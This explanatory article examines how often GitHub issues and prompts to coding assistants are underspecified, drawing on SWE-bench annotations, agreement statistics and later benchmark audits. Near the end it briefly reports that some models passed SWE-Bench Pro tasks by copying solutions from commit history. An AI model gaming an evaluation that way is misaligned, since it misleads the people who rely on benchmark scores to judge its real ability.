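# How often real GitHub issues and developer prompts to coding assistants are underspecified

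## What makes a programming request underspecified?

A programming request is underspecified when it lacks information that a competent developer would need to produce the intended result without guessing. For example, "Fix the date bug" is underspecified if the program mishandles dates in several places and the person means only one of them. Researchers have tried to measure how common these requests are in public issue trackers, where people report software problems, and in the messages developers type to AI coding assistants. Their figures differ widely, partly because they use "underspecified" to mean different things.

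### Issues, pull requests and hidden tests

GitHub is a website where developers keep their projects' code and discuss changes to it. An issue is a post in a project's tracker that reports a bug or asks for a feature. Its writer may be a maintainer who knows the code thoroughly or a user who has just seen an error message for the first time. To resolve the issue, someone edits the code and submits the edit as a pull request, a proposed change with its own discussion thread. If the maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the project.

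Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) turned this routine into a benchmark for language models, *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's automated tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after applying the rest of the pull request, and kept the 2,294 tasks in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

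In each task, the AI system gets the issue text and the project's code from before the fix, and it has to edit the code. It doesn't see the tests or the change the project accepted (the reference solution, or "gold patch"). Its edit counts as correct if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests of existing behaviour still pass. The issue text averages 195 words and the codebase averages 438,000 lines, so most of what a solver can learn about the task is in the code.

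The contributors wrote these tests to check their own changes and had no reason to consider someone attempting the same issue without seeing their solution. A test can therefore depend on a decision that is not stated in the issue.

### What the assistant can see

In *Towards Detecting Prompt Knowledge Gaps for Improved LLM-guided Issue Resolution*, Ehsani, Pathak and Chatterjee (2025) studied developers' ChatGPT conversations and marked a prompt as missing context if it left out essentials such as the code, the error log or what the developer had already tried. That is a reasonable standard for a chatbot in a browser, which has access only to what the developer pastes in.

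A coding agent can find some of the information missing from a request itself. In *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the agent could edit the project's files, run commands and scripts, and read the output. The paper suggests that better programming models make up for missing detail partly by reproducing the error themselves. "Why does the login test fail?" is close to unanswerable for a chatbot that can't see the code, but it is an ordinary request for an agent, which can run the test.

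The same request can be underspecified for one assistant and adequate for another that has access to more files. But an agent can't find out what the person wants from files if nobody has written it down.

### What researchers count

The strictest of the common measures is a judgement about an expert. OpenAI's *SWE-bench Annotation Instructions* told software developers to imagine an experienced engineer who has the issue text and the whole codebase but cannot ask anyone for clarification. They then gave each issue a severity label:

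| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is clear what a successful solution requires |
| 1 | There are blanks to fill in, but one sensible interpretation |
| 2 | The issue is vague, and it is unclear what success would look like |
| 3 | The task is almost impossible to understand without more information |

A label of 2 or 3 disqualified the issue. The best-known estimate for GitHub issues, 38.3% in OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), is based on this scale. Vijayvargiya and colleagues adopted the same standard and defined underspecificity as missing information that "would prevent an expert" from creating a successful solution. Their definition is a little stricter than the scale, because a label of 2 means that success is unclear, and an expert might still guess right.

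Ehsani and colleagues instead read developers' prompts and sorted the gaps they found into four types. Missing context is a lack of background. Missing specification is a lack of technical facts, such as the programming language. Unclear instructions are hard to follow or open to several interpretations, as in "noe to how to run all togathor and display in website". Multiple context means that the developer has mixed several problems together, even if no fact is missing. The researchers had to decide that a missing detail was essential, but not that an expert would fail without it.

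The most generous measure counts a request as underspecified if it lacks a category of information. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) takes its categories from GitHub's default issue templates. A bug report can contain a problem statement, the desired behaviour, steps to reproduce the fault, environment details (such as software versions) and additional information. A feature request can contain a problem statement, a motivation and additional information. The study used a language model to label which of these each request contained. Of the real prompts to coding agents, 88% contained only a problem statement, sometimes with additional information such as a link or a date.

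This last method gives the highest numbers because each category on the list is another way for a request to fall short, and nobody has to judge whether a missing item mattered. The list describes a full issue report, which many tasks don't need. For example, "Rename this function to `load_config` everywhere" doesn't need a stated motivation, but this method would count it as missing.

The same method gives high rates of underspecification even for requests that people have already vetted. Kim and colleagues applied their categories to 1,229 problems from SWE-bench Verified (500 tasks that OpenAI released after its annotators screened out the vague ones) and SWE-bench Pro (a harder successor). About two-thirds of the problems lacked at least one required category, and only 403 contained them all.

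An issue from SymPy, a Python library for algebra, shows how much measures of underspecification can disagree. The writer calls the function `kernS` on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` and pastes the resulting error, but doesn't say what the function should have returned or which software versions they were running. OpenAI published the issue as an example of a good task, with a severity label of 0, because any developer can see that the function should return the expression instead of crashing. A measure that counts missing categories of information would still mark the desired behaviour as missing.

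A report can meet one measure of completeness but not another. For example, it can fill in every heading of a template and still not give an expert enough to work with, if the entry under "desired behaviour" is "it should work properly".

### Recoverable, free and decisive details

These counts differ in what happens to the missing detail once somebody starts work. Some missing details can be recovered. For example, few people who report a bug know which file contains it, but a developer with access to the project can search for it. Vijayvargiya and colleagues call such details navigational and treat them as redundant because they can be found this way. However, an agent may not find them. In an experiment where agents could question a simulated user, they compared tasks in which the agent had obtained the file locations with tasks in which it had not. DeepSeek-v2, an older model, solved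 13.2% of tasks when it had the locations from the user and 4.6% when it did not. Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model, solved 67.2% and 60.8%. The agents chose when to ask, so the comparison is not a clean experiment, but it fits the idea that a better solver can recover more missing details.

Recovering missing context also takes effort. In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred context, such as which data source to use, in 48 agent tasks. Their agents then used about 66,600 more tokens (the units in which models read and write text) per run than with full instructions, and did not succeed more often.

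Other details are missing because the person does not care about them. Someone who asks for a progress bar on a slow export may accept any width and any fill character, so the developer can choose. OpenAI's annotation scale allows for this by requiring the "what" of a solution to be clear while letting the engineer work out the "how". Specifying every such detail in advance would take longer than making some of the changes.

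A detail is decisive if the result depends on it and the code does not contain it. Suppose a user reports that an import crashes when it meets a date before 1970. The developer can find the crash in minutes, but the owner of the data has to decide whether the program should accept such dates, skip those rows or reject the file, and each answer leads to different code. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they deleted parts of bug reports and gave the rest to four models. Removing the reproduction steps, the environment and the additional information made little difference on average, but removing the desired behaviour reduced the solve rate by 8 percentage points.

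Decisive details can be missing from a request without anyone noticing. Huang and colleagues also withheld or blurred constraints, such as a rule against opening certain files. Agents finished the work only 2.1 points less often, but the share of runs that followed the rules fell by 73 points. Part of that drop occurred because the researchers scored agents on rules that the request no longer stated. The test still fairly represents a user who has a rule in mind but forgets to mention it.

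A request can also be ambiguous, when it addresses the point but can be read in two ways. For example, "Sort the list by date" is ambiguous if the records have both a creation date and a modification date. Vijayvargiya and colleagues distinguish ambiguity from underspecificity, where the information is missing. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *LHAW*, but one of their examples of missing information, "List top customers", could also count as ambiguous, because "top" could mean by revenue or by number of orders. The distinction matters little for counting underspecified requests, because the developer has to guess in both cases and label 2 of the annotation scale covers both.

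Whether a request is ambiguous or missing information might affect how well the agent does. In a trial with one model, Pu and colleagues found that a vague phrase such as "the file" could do more harm than deleting the detail, because the agent proceeded on an assumption about which file was meant. But Huang and colleagues, who tested five models in four agent programs, found that missing information lowered success more on average than ambiguous information did. Their test was broader, though neither study used requests written by real users.

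Pu and colleagues also classify missing details without relying on anyone's opinion. They remove a detail from a complete task, let an agent attempt what is left *n* times, and count the successes, *c*, and the different end states, *k*. If *c* = 0, the detail was "outcome-critical". If *c* > 0 and *k* > 1, the attempts diverged, which suggests that the agent was guessing. If *c* > 0 and *k* = 1, every attempt reached the same successful end state and the loss was "benign". However, *c* can also be 0 because removing the detail turned the request into a different task. If a request to find users between 18 and 34 loses its age range, for example, the agent will reliably return all users, which is correct for the new request but doesn't match the original answer key. Pu and colleagues set such cases aside as new tasks.

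The procedure measures something real, but only relative to a particular agent, and the label "benign" does not distinguish a fact the agent found in the code from a lucky default it picks every time. The procedure also requires a complete version of the request. Naturally vague issues have no complete version, so most estimates of how often real requests are underspecified still depend on someone's reading of the text.

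### The ignored `copy` parameter

One SWE-bench task contains nearly all of these cases. It comes from scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, and is numbered 14520 after the pull request listed for the change in scikit-learn's *Version 0.22* changelog. The issue is about `TfidfVectorizer`, which converts documents into numerical word weights. The writer had noticed that one of its methods accepts a setting called `copy` but never uses it, and instead has `copy=False` fixed inside it. The writer linked to the two lines of code and ended by asking, "Is there anything I am missing?"

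A developer who opens the file can confirm the observation at once, but the right response is less clear. The inconsistency might be deliberate. If it is a mistake, the maintainers could either make the setting work as its name implies or delete it. They chose to deprecate it, keeping the setting for now but adding a warning that a later release will remove it.

The hidden test passes only if the code issues that warning in the exact words of the accepted change, which state that the parameter is unused and deprecated since version 0.22 and that backward compatibility will end in 0.24. According to OpenAI, the contributors chose those words after some discussion in the pull request, which the AI system cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible.

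The report lacked three kinds of information. The decision to deprecate mattered most, and it belonged to the project's contributors. Someone who knew the project's habits could perhaps have guessed the version numbers, since the same changelog schedules other changes for 0.24. The phrasing of the warning made no difference to users, and the choice would have been free if the test hadn't required a particular phrasing. The person who wrote the report knew none of this and was asking a question themselves, so an assistant that asked them for clarification would have learned nothing.

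OpenAI's instructions used number 14520 as the example of both a vague issue (label 2) and a test that is too narrow or checks for something other than what the issue is about (label 3 on a separate scale for tests). The same instructions warn annotators about tests that rely on a name or an error message that first appeared in the reference solution. Fixing either fault would leave the other. Adding "please deprecate this parameter" would make the report clear enough for most engineers, but their solutions would still fail because the test requires particular wording in the warning. If the test accepted any deprecation warning, an engineer who reasonably made `copy` work would still fail, because nothing in the original report rules out that fix.

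## How many SWE-bench issues did annotators judge too vague to solve?

Task 14520 has both a vague report and an unfair test, and both faults are common in SWE-bench. In 2024, OpenAI had software developers check 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks for these faults. In 38.3% of the tasks, at least one developer flagged the issue as underspecified, and in 61.1%, at least one flagged the tests as liable to reject correct solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks for these or other reasons.

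The 38.3% is the share of issues that at least one of three readers considered too vague to solve. All three considered only 3.6% too vague.

### How OpenAI collected the labels

OpenAI picked the 1,699 tasks at random from the 2,294 in SWE-bench. Because the sample covers about 74% of the benchmark, sampling error could shift the 38.3% by only about one percentage point either way.

The annotators were 93 developers with experience in Python. Each first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had carefully labelled. Three developers then labelled each task separately. They were not necessarily experts in the projects, but they had time to get to know the code. *SPICE* (Oliva, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to automate this kind of labelling, estimates that the work took about 2,265 hours, or roughly 27 minutes per label.

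Following OpenAI's instructions, annotators first looked through the pull request that had fixed the issue and the relevant code, then read the issue. They were not allowed to follow external links or read the comments below the post, because an AI system attempting the task would not have them either. They had to decide whether the text was "well-specified enough for a meaningful attempt at a solution".

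The annotators answered with one of the four severity labels. Labels 1 and 2 both describe an incomplete issue, but label 1 means that it still has one sensible interpretation. Of the two, only label 2 disqualifies the issue. Suppose a report says that a function crashes when it receives an empty list. One annotator assumes that the function should return an empty list and chooses 1. Another, who read the report just as carefully, also considers that the function might need to raise a clearer error instead and chooses 2.

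A small change in how strictly annotators applied the scale could therefore change the result a lot. Reviewers for *MobileDev-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile app issues, used the same scale on 541 candidate tasks. They gave 57.1% of the issues a 0, 27.4% a 1, 8.7% a 2 and 6.8% a 3, and rejected the 15.5% that scored 2 or 3. If they had moved half of the 1s to 2, they would have rejected 29%.

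After rating the issue, OpenAI's annotators studied the reference solution and the tests, and rated the tests on a separate scale from 0 to 3. They could go back to the issue at any point. They had to explain each rating in at least 100 characters, and could report any other major problem with the task.

### One flag was enough

OpenAI kept the highest of the three labels for each task. If two annotators gave an issue a 0 and the third gave it a 2, the issue counted as a 2 and OpenAI removed it. The company reasoned that annotators can easily miss a problem. It accepted that the filter would discard some good tasks and described it as "likely to be overzealous".

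This rule makes sense for building a benchmark, because OpenAI wanted 500 sound tasks and had more than three times as many to choose from, so it lost little by wrongly rejecting some. But the rule inflates an estimate of how common vague issues are, and the inflation grows with the number of annotators, since five would have flagged more of the same issues than three did.

The 38.3% figure is consistent with each annotator flagging between 12.8% and 38.3% of issues on average. The low end, a third of 38.3%, assumes that no two of the three annotators ever flagged the same issue, and the high end assumes that they always flagged the same ones. If each annotator flagged issues independently with probability *f*, then 1 − (1 − *f*)³ = 0.383, and *f* is about 15%.

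OpenAI published the individual labels, and later researchers have used them to narrow the range. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026), by a team at Zhejiang University, reduced each label to "well-specified" (0 or 1) or "underspecified" (2 or 3) and kept the 1,110 issues on which all three annotators agreed, though the team later discarded 34 of these because of errors in the labels. The annotators unanimously called 61 of the 1,110 underspecified, and they disagreed on another 589 issues. At least one annotator therefore called 650 issues underspecified, which is OpenAI's 38.3%.

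Each of the 589 issues had one or two flags. The annotators therefore produced between 772 and 1,361 flags in 5,097 labels, so on average an annotator flagged between 15% and 27% of issues.

Oliva and colleagues measured agreement between annotators by calculating Krippendorff's alpha for the released labels. Alpha is 1 if annotators always agree and 0 if they agree no more often than chance. For the clarity of issues, they report 0.24 in one place and 0.21 in another, far below the 0.67 they treat as the minimum for reliable labels. Two annotators of the same issue agreed about 77% of the time, but they would agree about 70% of the time by chance because annotators call most issues clear.

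Alpha equals 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs that disagree and *D*ₑ is the share that would disagree by chance. When three annotators split, two of the three pairs disagree, whichever way the split goes. So *D*ₒ is 2/3 × 589/1,699, or about 0.231. If a single annotator flags a share *f* of issues, *D*ₑ is about 2*f*(1 − *f*). Assuming that both values of alpha refer to the two-way labels, 0.24 gives an *f* of 18.7% and 0.21 gives 17.8%. Knowing the total number of flags also tells us how many of the 589 issues had two of them, and so how many a majority vote would have rejected:

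| Rule for calling an issue underspecified | Share of the 1,699 issues |
|---|---|
| At least one of three annotators flags it | 38.3% |
| One annotator, picked at random, flags it | about 18% (estimate) |
| At least two of three flag it | about 11–15% (estimate) |
| All three flag it | 3.6% |

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) used examples from OpenAI's annotations to train a model to judge task quality. Of the 413 examples they held back for validation, 84 (20%) counted as unclear. This matches the second row, but it is only a rough check. They do not explain how they handled the three labels per issue, so the match may be a coincidence.

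### Was the lone annotator right?

By these estimates, roughly two-thirds of the 650 flagged issues had an objection from only one annotator. Whether 38.3% is a fair figure depends mostly on how much weight those single objections deserve.

OpenAI's reasoning supports trusting a lone annotator who flags an issue. Two out of three readers might not think of a second reasonable interpretation, and the one who did also had to write down a reason, so few of these flags can be slips. Annotators certainly missed some problems. The 34 issues that the Zhejiang team discarded had passed unanimously, mostly or entirely because annotators overlooked the rule to ignore external links, which were the only source of key information such as the error message. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that 5–10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified were still defective after filtering, and the 2026 audits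 summarised in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) point to a higher figure.

On the other hand, a lone flag can mean that one annotator was stricter than the others or knew less about the project. In *SWE-rebench V2*, Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026) had eight model configurations label OpenAI's issues using the same rubric, and compared the results with the highest of the three human labels. When a model called an issue underspecified, at least one human had usually done the same (59–92% of the time, depending on the model). But the models flagged only 5–24% of the issues that at least one human had flagged. This is consistent with most of the 650 being borderline cases, although it could also mean that the models are too lenient.

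All three annotators flagged 61 of the issues. If each had flagged 15% of issues independently, all three would have flagged only five or six. The annotators were therefore responding to something in the issues, but they had different thresholds for calling an issue too vague.

More training might not fix the disagreement between annotators. Oliva and colleagues applied OpenAI's rubric to 840 issues from SWE-Gym, a similar collection of tasks. Their seven annotators were software engineering researchers, each with at least three years of professional development experience. The annotators practised on OpenAI's published labels for a week, then met at least once a week to discuss disagreements. Their alpha for issue clarity still ranged from 0.24 to 0.46. Oliva and colleagues concluded that what makes an issue well-specified is "inherently subjective".

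About 18% is therefore the better estimate of how often a developer would find one of these issues too vague. The 38.3% figure is closer to an upper limit, because it includes every issue in which any one of three annotators found a serious gap, even if the gap would not have stopped the other two.

### Vague issues usually had suspect tests

By the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, all three annotators agreed about the tests in 981 tasks, fewer than the 1,110 for issues. But they flagged tests much more often, so they would have agreed less by chance, and alpha was higher for tests, at 0.41. All three considered the tests inadequate in 321 tasks but the issue underspecified in only 61. Annotators can more easily agree that a test requires an exact error message missing from the issue than agree on how much a competent engineer could guess.

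The two problems also often occurred together. The 38.3% of tasks with flagged issues and the 61.1% with flagged tests add up to 99.4%, but OpenAI removed only 68.3% of tasks, so at least 31.1% must have had both flags. The true figure could be higher, because OpenAI may have removed some tasks for other reasons. This means at least 81% of the issues that annotators flagged as vague also had flagged tests, compared with at most 49% of the issues that passed as clear.

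OpenAI removed few tasks only because their descriptions were vague. It would have removed 61.1% of tasks because of their tests alone, and vague descriptions accounted for at most another 7.2%.

This overlap makes it hard to tell how much the vagueness lowered scores. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Verified contains a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the filter removed many nearly impossible tasks. However, when a model fails on a vague issue with an overly narrow test, the vagueness may have led it to write the wrong fix, or the test may have rejected a good one.

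One explanation for the overlap is that vague issues cause the problem with the tests. If an issue leaves an important choice open, the contributor has to make it, and the tests then require that choice. Someone who reasonably chooses differently will fail, so annotators flag both the issue and the tests.

But the annotators had opened the pull request before they rated the issue, so they knew what the contributors had done. An issue may look complete until the reader learns that the accepted solution also renamed an argument and added a warning. Reference solutions averaged 74 lines for the issues that all three annotators called underspecified, compared with 26 for those that all three called clear. The underspecified issues also had shorter descriptions, at 156 words compared with 202. Perhaps large changes need more explanation than these issues gave. Or perhaps the annotators saw how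 little of a large change the issue mentioned and marked it down for that.

Hindsight can also have the opposite effect, making a vague issue seem clear to someone who knows the solution. Badertdinov and colleagues tested something close to this in *SWE-rebench V2*, with a language model in place of the annotator. The model caught 24% of the issues that a human had flagged when it had only the issue text, but 10% when it also had the reference solution and the tests. The share of all issues that it called underspecified also fell, from about 12% to about 5%. People may react differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that seeing the solution inflated OpenAI's figure.

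Annotators could at least tell unclear issues from unfair tests. Aggarwal and Hu found 112 tasks that OpenAI had excluded because all three annotators thought the tests might reject valid solutions, even though all three rated the issue as clear. The Zhejiang team describes a task from Django, a Python web framework, in which the issue asks for the template filter `length_is` to be deprecated in favour of `length`. Unlike the report behind number 14520, this issue states what should happen. However, the test requires a warning whose exact wording the issue does not give, and the annotators judged the test inadequate.

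A cleaner design would have had one group of annotators rate the issues without seeing the solutions and another group rate the tests. OpenAI had a practical reason not to do this, since it wanted to find tasks that were unfair as a whole. In a 2026 audit, it again had five engineers judge each task using the description, the tests and the reference solution. Because the original annotators could see the solutions, nobody knows how many of the 650 issues would have looked vague to someone who had read only the issue and the code.

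### From SWE-bench to other issues

All of SWE-bench's issues come from 12 Python projects, which *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) describes as well maintained. The projects include web frameworks and libraries for scientific computing and data processing, so the people who report problems are mostly programmers. They probably write better reports than the users of an ordinary app, and if so, OpenAI's figure is too low for GitHub in general.

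The limited evidence from other projects doesn't support that expectation. For *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025), two annotators followed OpenAI's guidelines to label each of 2,456 candidate tasks in seven other programming languages, including Java, Go and Rust. According to the counts in *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?*, both flagged the issue in 87 tasks and they disagreed in 413, so each annotator flagged about 12% of issues on average. That is lower than the figure of about 18% for SWE-bench. The 15.5% for mobile apps is also well below 38.3%, and a little below 18%. Different annotators worked on each collection, and annotators disagree so much within one collection that gaps of this size between collections may be due more to the annotators than to the issues.

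A clearer bias comes from including only resolved issues. For every issue in SWE-bench, a contributor understood the request well enough to write a fix, add or change a test and get the maintainers to accept it. If a user writes "it stopped working after the update" and never answers follow-up questions, the maintainers will probably close the issue without changing any code, and it can't become a SWE-bench task. The worst reports on GitHub are therefore missing from the sample, and OpenAI's figure is too low as an estimate for all GitHub issues.

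The annotators' unfamiliarity with the projects probably led them to judge more issues too vague. A regular contributor to Django knows how the project usually deprecates a feature and which kind of error it raises for bad input, and can fill in those details without noticing they are missing. A newcomer may see several possibilities. Oliva and colleagues needed up to two hours to get used to each new project, and decided that large-scale labelling was impractical without the project's active contributors. Unfamiliarity can also have the opposite effect, since a newcomer may accept a request as clear when a maintainer would see that it conflicts with another part of the code. But under the rubric, annotators had to imagine an experienced engineer with full access to the codebase, and on the whole a newcomer is likely to underestimate what that engineer could work out.

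Finally, the annotators had only the text of the original post. On GitHub, a maintainer can ask which version the user is running, and the contributor who writes the fix can read the reply. Some issues that looked vague to the annotators may have been clear by the time anyone worked on them. Images caused a smaller problem. OpenAI told annotators only after the work had begun that they should assume any images in the post were visible, so some earlier labels may be too harsh.

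The figure is therefore too high for human contributors, who can read the comments and add to them. An AI system attempting a SWE-bench task can do neither. The same is true of a coding agent told to fix a newly posted issue without asking questions.

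## Do later audits of coding benchmarks find the same problem?

Auditors found faults in many of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, even though OpenAI had filtered them in 2024. They also found faults in SWE-Bench Pro, whose builders rewrote the issue texts to add missing information. Usually, the hidden tests require something the issue text doesn't mention. The text often seems clear when read alone, so the share of faulty tasks is a poor measure of how often people write vague issues.

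### Faults that survived the 2024 filter

Epoch AI's *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) estimates that 5–10% of the benchmark is defective. Brand and Denain found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They read 40 of these, checking for unclear descriptions and overly strict tests, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. At that rate, invalid tasks among the 85 would make up about 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two submissions had solved brought the total to 10%.

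Forty tasks is a small sample, and sampling error alone would allow a rate of about 22% to 50% among the unsolved tasks. Brand and Denain also judged strictly because they wanted an upper bound. They rejected one task because the issue mentions a failure with negative hours while the tests also check negative minutes, though many engineers would have fixed both. On the other hand, their calculation leaves out any faults in tasks that three or more submissions had solved. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, repeats the 5–10% figure but carries the label "Flawed".

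A larger audit followed in February 2026, in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company took 138 tasks that o3, one of its models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault that one of them flagged, so a lone objection no longer settled the matter as it had in 2024. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

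| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check for functions the description doesn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 struggled with. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so tasks with such tests are overrepresented among the failures. For the rate to hold across the whole benchmark, about 215 of the 362 tasks that o3 solved consistently would also need to be faulty, and o3 is very unlikely to have consistently passed that many tests if they rejected correct solutions.

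If the audit's reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty, which is well above Epoch AI's upper estimate. The other 362 tasks probably contain a few more. In some of them, o3 may have happened to choose the detail that the test required. Tests that let incomplete solutions through would also rarely show up in a sample of failures.

Of the 82 tasks, the 26 with wide tests (5.2% of the benchmark) come closest to being underspecified, because their tests require behaviour that the description leaves out. Three annotators had passed each of them in 2024.

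Even these 26 issues are not necessarily vague. OpenAI's example of a wide test is a task from SymPy, the algebra library. The issue reports that the function `nthroot_mod` misses the root 0 in certain equations, states the condition under which this happens and gives a call that shows it. The report is complete, and an engineer could start work from it at once. But the pull request also fixed two other issues, and its tests cover all three. The benchmark's builders included the text of only this one, so the task lacks requirements that were stated in the other two.

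The request in the example of a narrow test is even less vague. A user of pylint, a tool that checks Python code, asks for its diagrams to show type hints. The issue includes sample code, the current output, the expected output and the software versions. The contributor who added the feature wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name. A solution without a function of that name fails at the import, before the tests check anything.

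A model can also pass such tests without working out what they require. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning included the detail that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, so its training data evidently covered the project's later history. Counting only unsolved tasks, as Brand and Denain largely did, therefore misses some faulty ones, and will miss more as models memorise more.

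### How SWE-Bench Pro's builders filled in the issues

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, which contains 1,865 tasks, 731 of them public. The benchmark's web page, Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, criticises other benchmarks for removing underspecified issues, since developers have to deal with them in practice. Scale kept such tasks and had people complete the text.

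*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes tasks with up to three parts. The first is a problem statement that writers composed from the original issue, the commit messages and the pull request, adding missing information where necessary. The second is a list of requirements based on the tests and the reference solution. If a test checks for an exact error message, the list quotes it, which would have fixed the wording problem in scikit-learn's task 14520. The third part, which only some tasks need, names the functions and classes that the tests will call. Reviewers also removed tests that were irrelevant to the description or too broad.

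One task asks Open Library, a site that catalogues books, to use Google Books as a fallback source of information. The problem statement reads like an unusually thorough feature request, explaining the need, the expected benefit and how to recognise success. The requirements then add two details that few engineers would have guessed from it: a function must be named `stage_from_google_books`, and the code must use a web address in a particular format.

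Deng and colleagues tested how much these additions matter by removing the requirements and the function names. GPT-5's solve rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. The researchers attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, especially when the task is to add a feature. Some of the drop may also come from losing information that any engineer would have needed, and the scores can't be used to separate the two causes. About two-thirds of the models' successes depended on details missing from a well-written problem statement.

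The additions created new faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of 100 random tasks with help from the language model Claude. Many requirement lists went far beyond what the tests check and described the reference solution in unnecessary detail. Many tests also barely checked the main request. One task asks that users with an invitation be able to register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. A prompt can therefore specify too much about the implementation and still omit something that a test requires.

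### What OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks and flagged 286. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter passed, so both totals exclude any faults it missed.

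The agent-assisted review classed 200 of the 731 tasks as broken (27.4%), and the engineers classed 249 as broken (34.1%). Both totals combine four faults: overly strict tests, underspecified prompts, tests with low coverage (which let incomplete solutions pass) and misleading prompts. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a misleading prompt from Open Library that calls for one space where the hidden test expects two. A developer who follows that prompt exactly will fail the test, but the prompt is not missing any information.

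Low coverage accounts for most of the gap between the two reviews. It was the main fault in 4.1% of tasks according to the agents and 9.4% according to the engineers. Assuming that each task has one main fault, the rest divides as follows:

| | Agent-assisted review | Five engineers per task |
|---|---|---|
| Judged broken | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Mainly low-coverage tests | about 30 (4.1%) | about 69 (9.4%) |
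| Mainly strict tests, underspecified prompts or misleading prompts | about 170 (23.3%) | about 180 (24.7%) |

The two reviews found almost the same number of tasks with faults that could make a correct solution fail, though not necessarily the same tasks. The share with underspecified prompts must be smaller. Faros AI, which sells evaluations of coding agents, reports in *OpenAI says 30% of SWE-Bench Pro is broken. We saw it first* that OpenAI found overly strict tests more often than any other fault. If that holds for both reviews, underspecified prompts can be the main fault in at most half of the tasks in the last row, or about 12% of all tasks. The engineers often gave a task several labels, so a missing requirement may be a secondary fault in other tasks.

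This 12% ceiling and the 5.2% from SWE-bench Verified refer to the same kind of fault. OpenAI notes that its "underspecified prompts" are what it called "wide tests" in February. The new name attributes the fault to the prompt instead of the tests, but the mismatch is the same, and a benchmark's builders could fix it by changing either one. In the SymPy task, they could add the two missing reports to the prompt or delete the tests for them.

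Neither figure measures how often issues are underspecified as people post them on GitHub. In SWE-Bench Pro, the auditors judged texts that paid writers had expanded with access to the tests and the reference solution. The original reports presumably left out far more, but OpenAI did not assess them. The remaining gaps show how hard it is to write a request that covers everything the tests check, even for a paid writer who has the tests and the solution.

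Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models had passed 80.3% of the public tasks by the time of the audit, which leaves 144 unsolved. That is fewer than the 170 to 180 tasks in the last row of the table, so models must have passed at least 26 tasks whose faults should have made correct solutions fail. Models may have included the unstated detail by luck in some cases and cheated in others. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark in June because some models copied the solution from the project's commit history.

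### How investigators separated ambiguity from missing requirements

The 2024 annotators had to imagine what an engineer could work out from the codebase. In the July audit, OpenAI let its investigating agents open the project's files, run tests and study where models had failed. The aim was to distinguish ordinary ambiguity, which nearby code or the project's conventions can resolve, from a requirement that nobody could reasonably infer. The agents investigated each task several times before a researcher read their summaries and decided.

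Suppose a prompt asks for a new export command without saying what should happen if the output file already exists, and a hidden test expects an error. If the project's other export commands all raise an error in that case, a careful engineer would do the same, and the prompt is only ambiguous. If they differ from one another, the required behavior can be found only in the test, and the prompt is underspecified.

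This method tests whether a missing detail is recoverable, but an investigator who has read the hidden test knows which precedent to look for, and so may overestimate how easy the detail was to recover. Models' failed attempts provide a partial check, because a requirement is harder to call obvious if several competent solutions all miss it. Faros AI, for example, examined 152 patches that had failed SWE-Bench Pro's tests but that its own language model had rated highly, and classified 23% as valid solutions whose design differed from the official fix. The company also used a language model for that classification and has a commercial interest in showing that tests are unreliable.

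In the other review, the engineers judged each task themselves before they could consult the automatic analysis. They were more likely than the agents to call a task broken. "Not broken" was not their most common label for any of the 286 flagged tasks, though OpenAI counted only 249 as broken, perhaps because it also considered how severe the faults were. Where the agents had assigned a category, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it in 74% of cases. OpenAI concluded that the agents had identified the same broad faults but missed some that occurred together.

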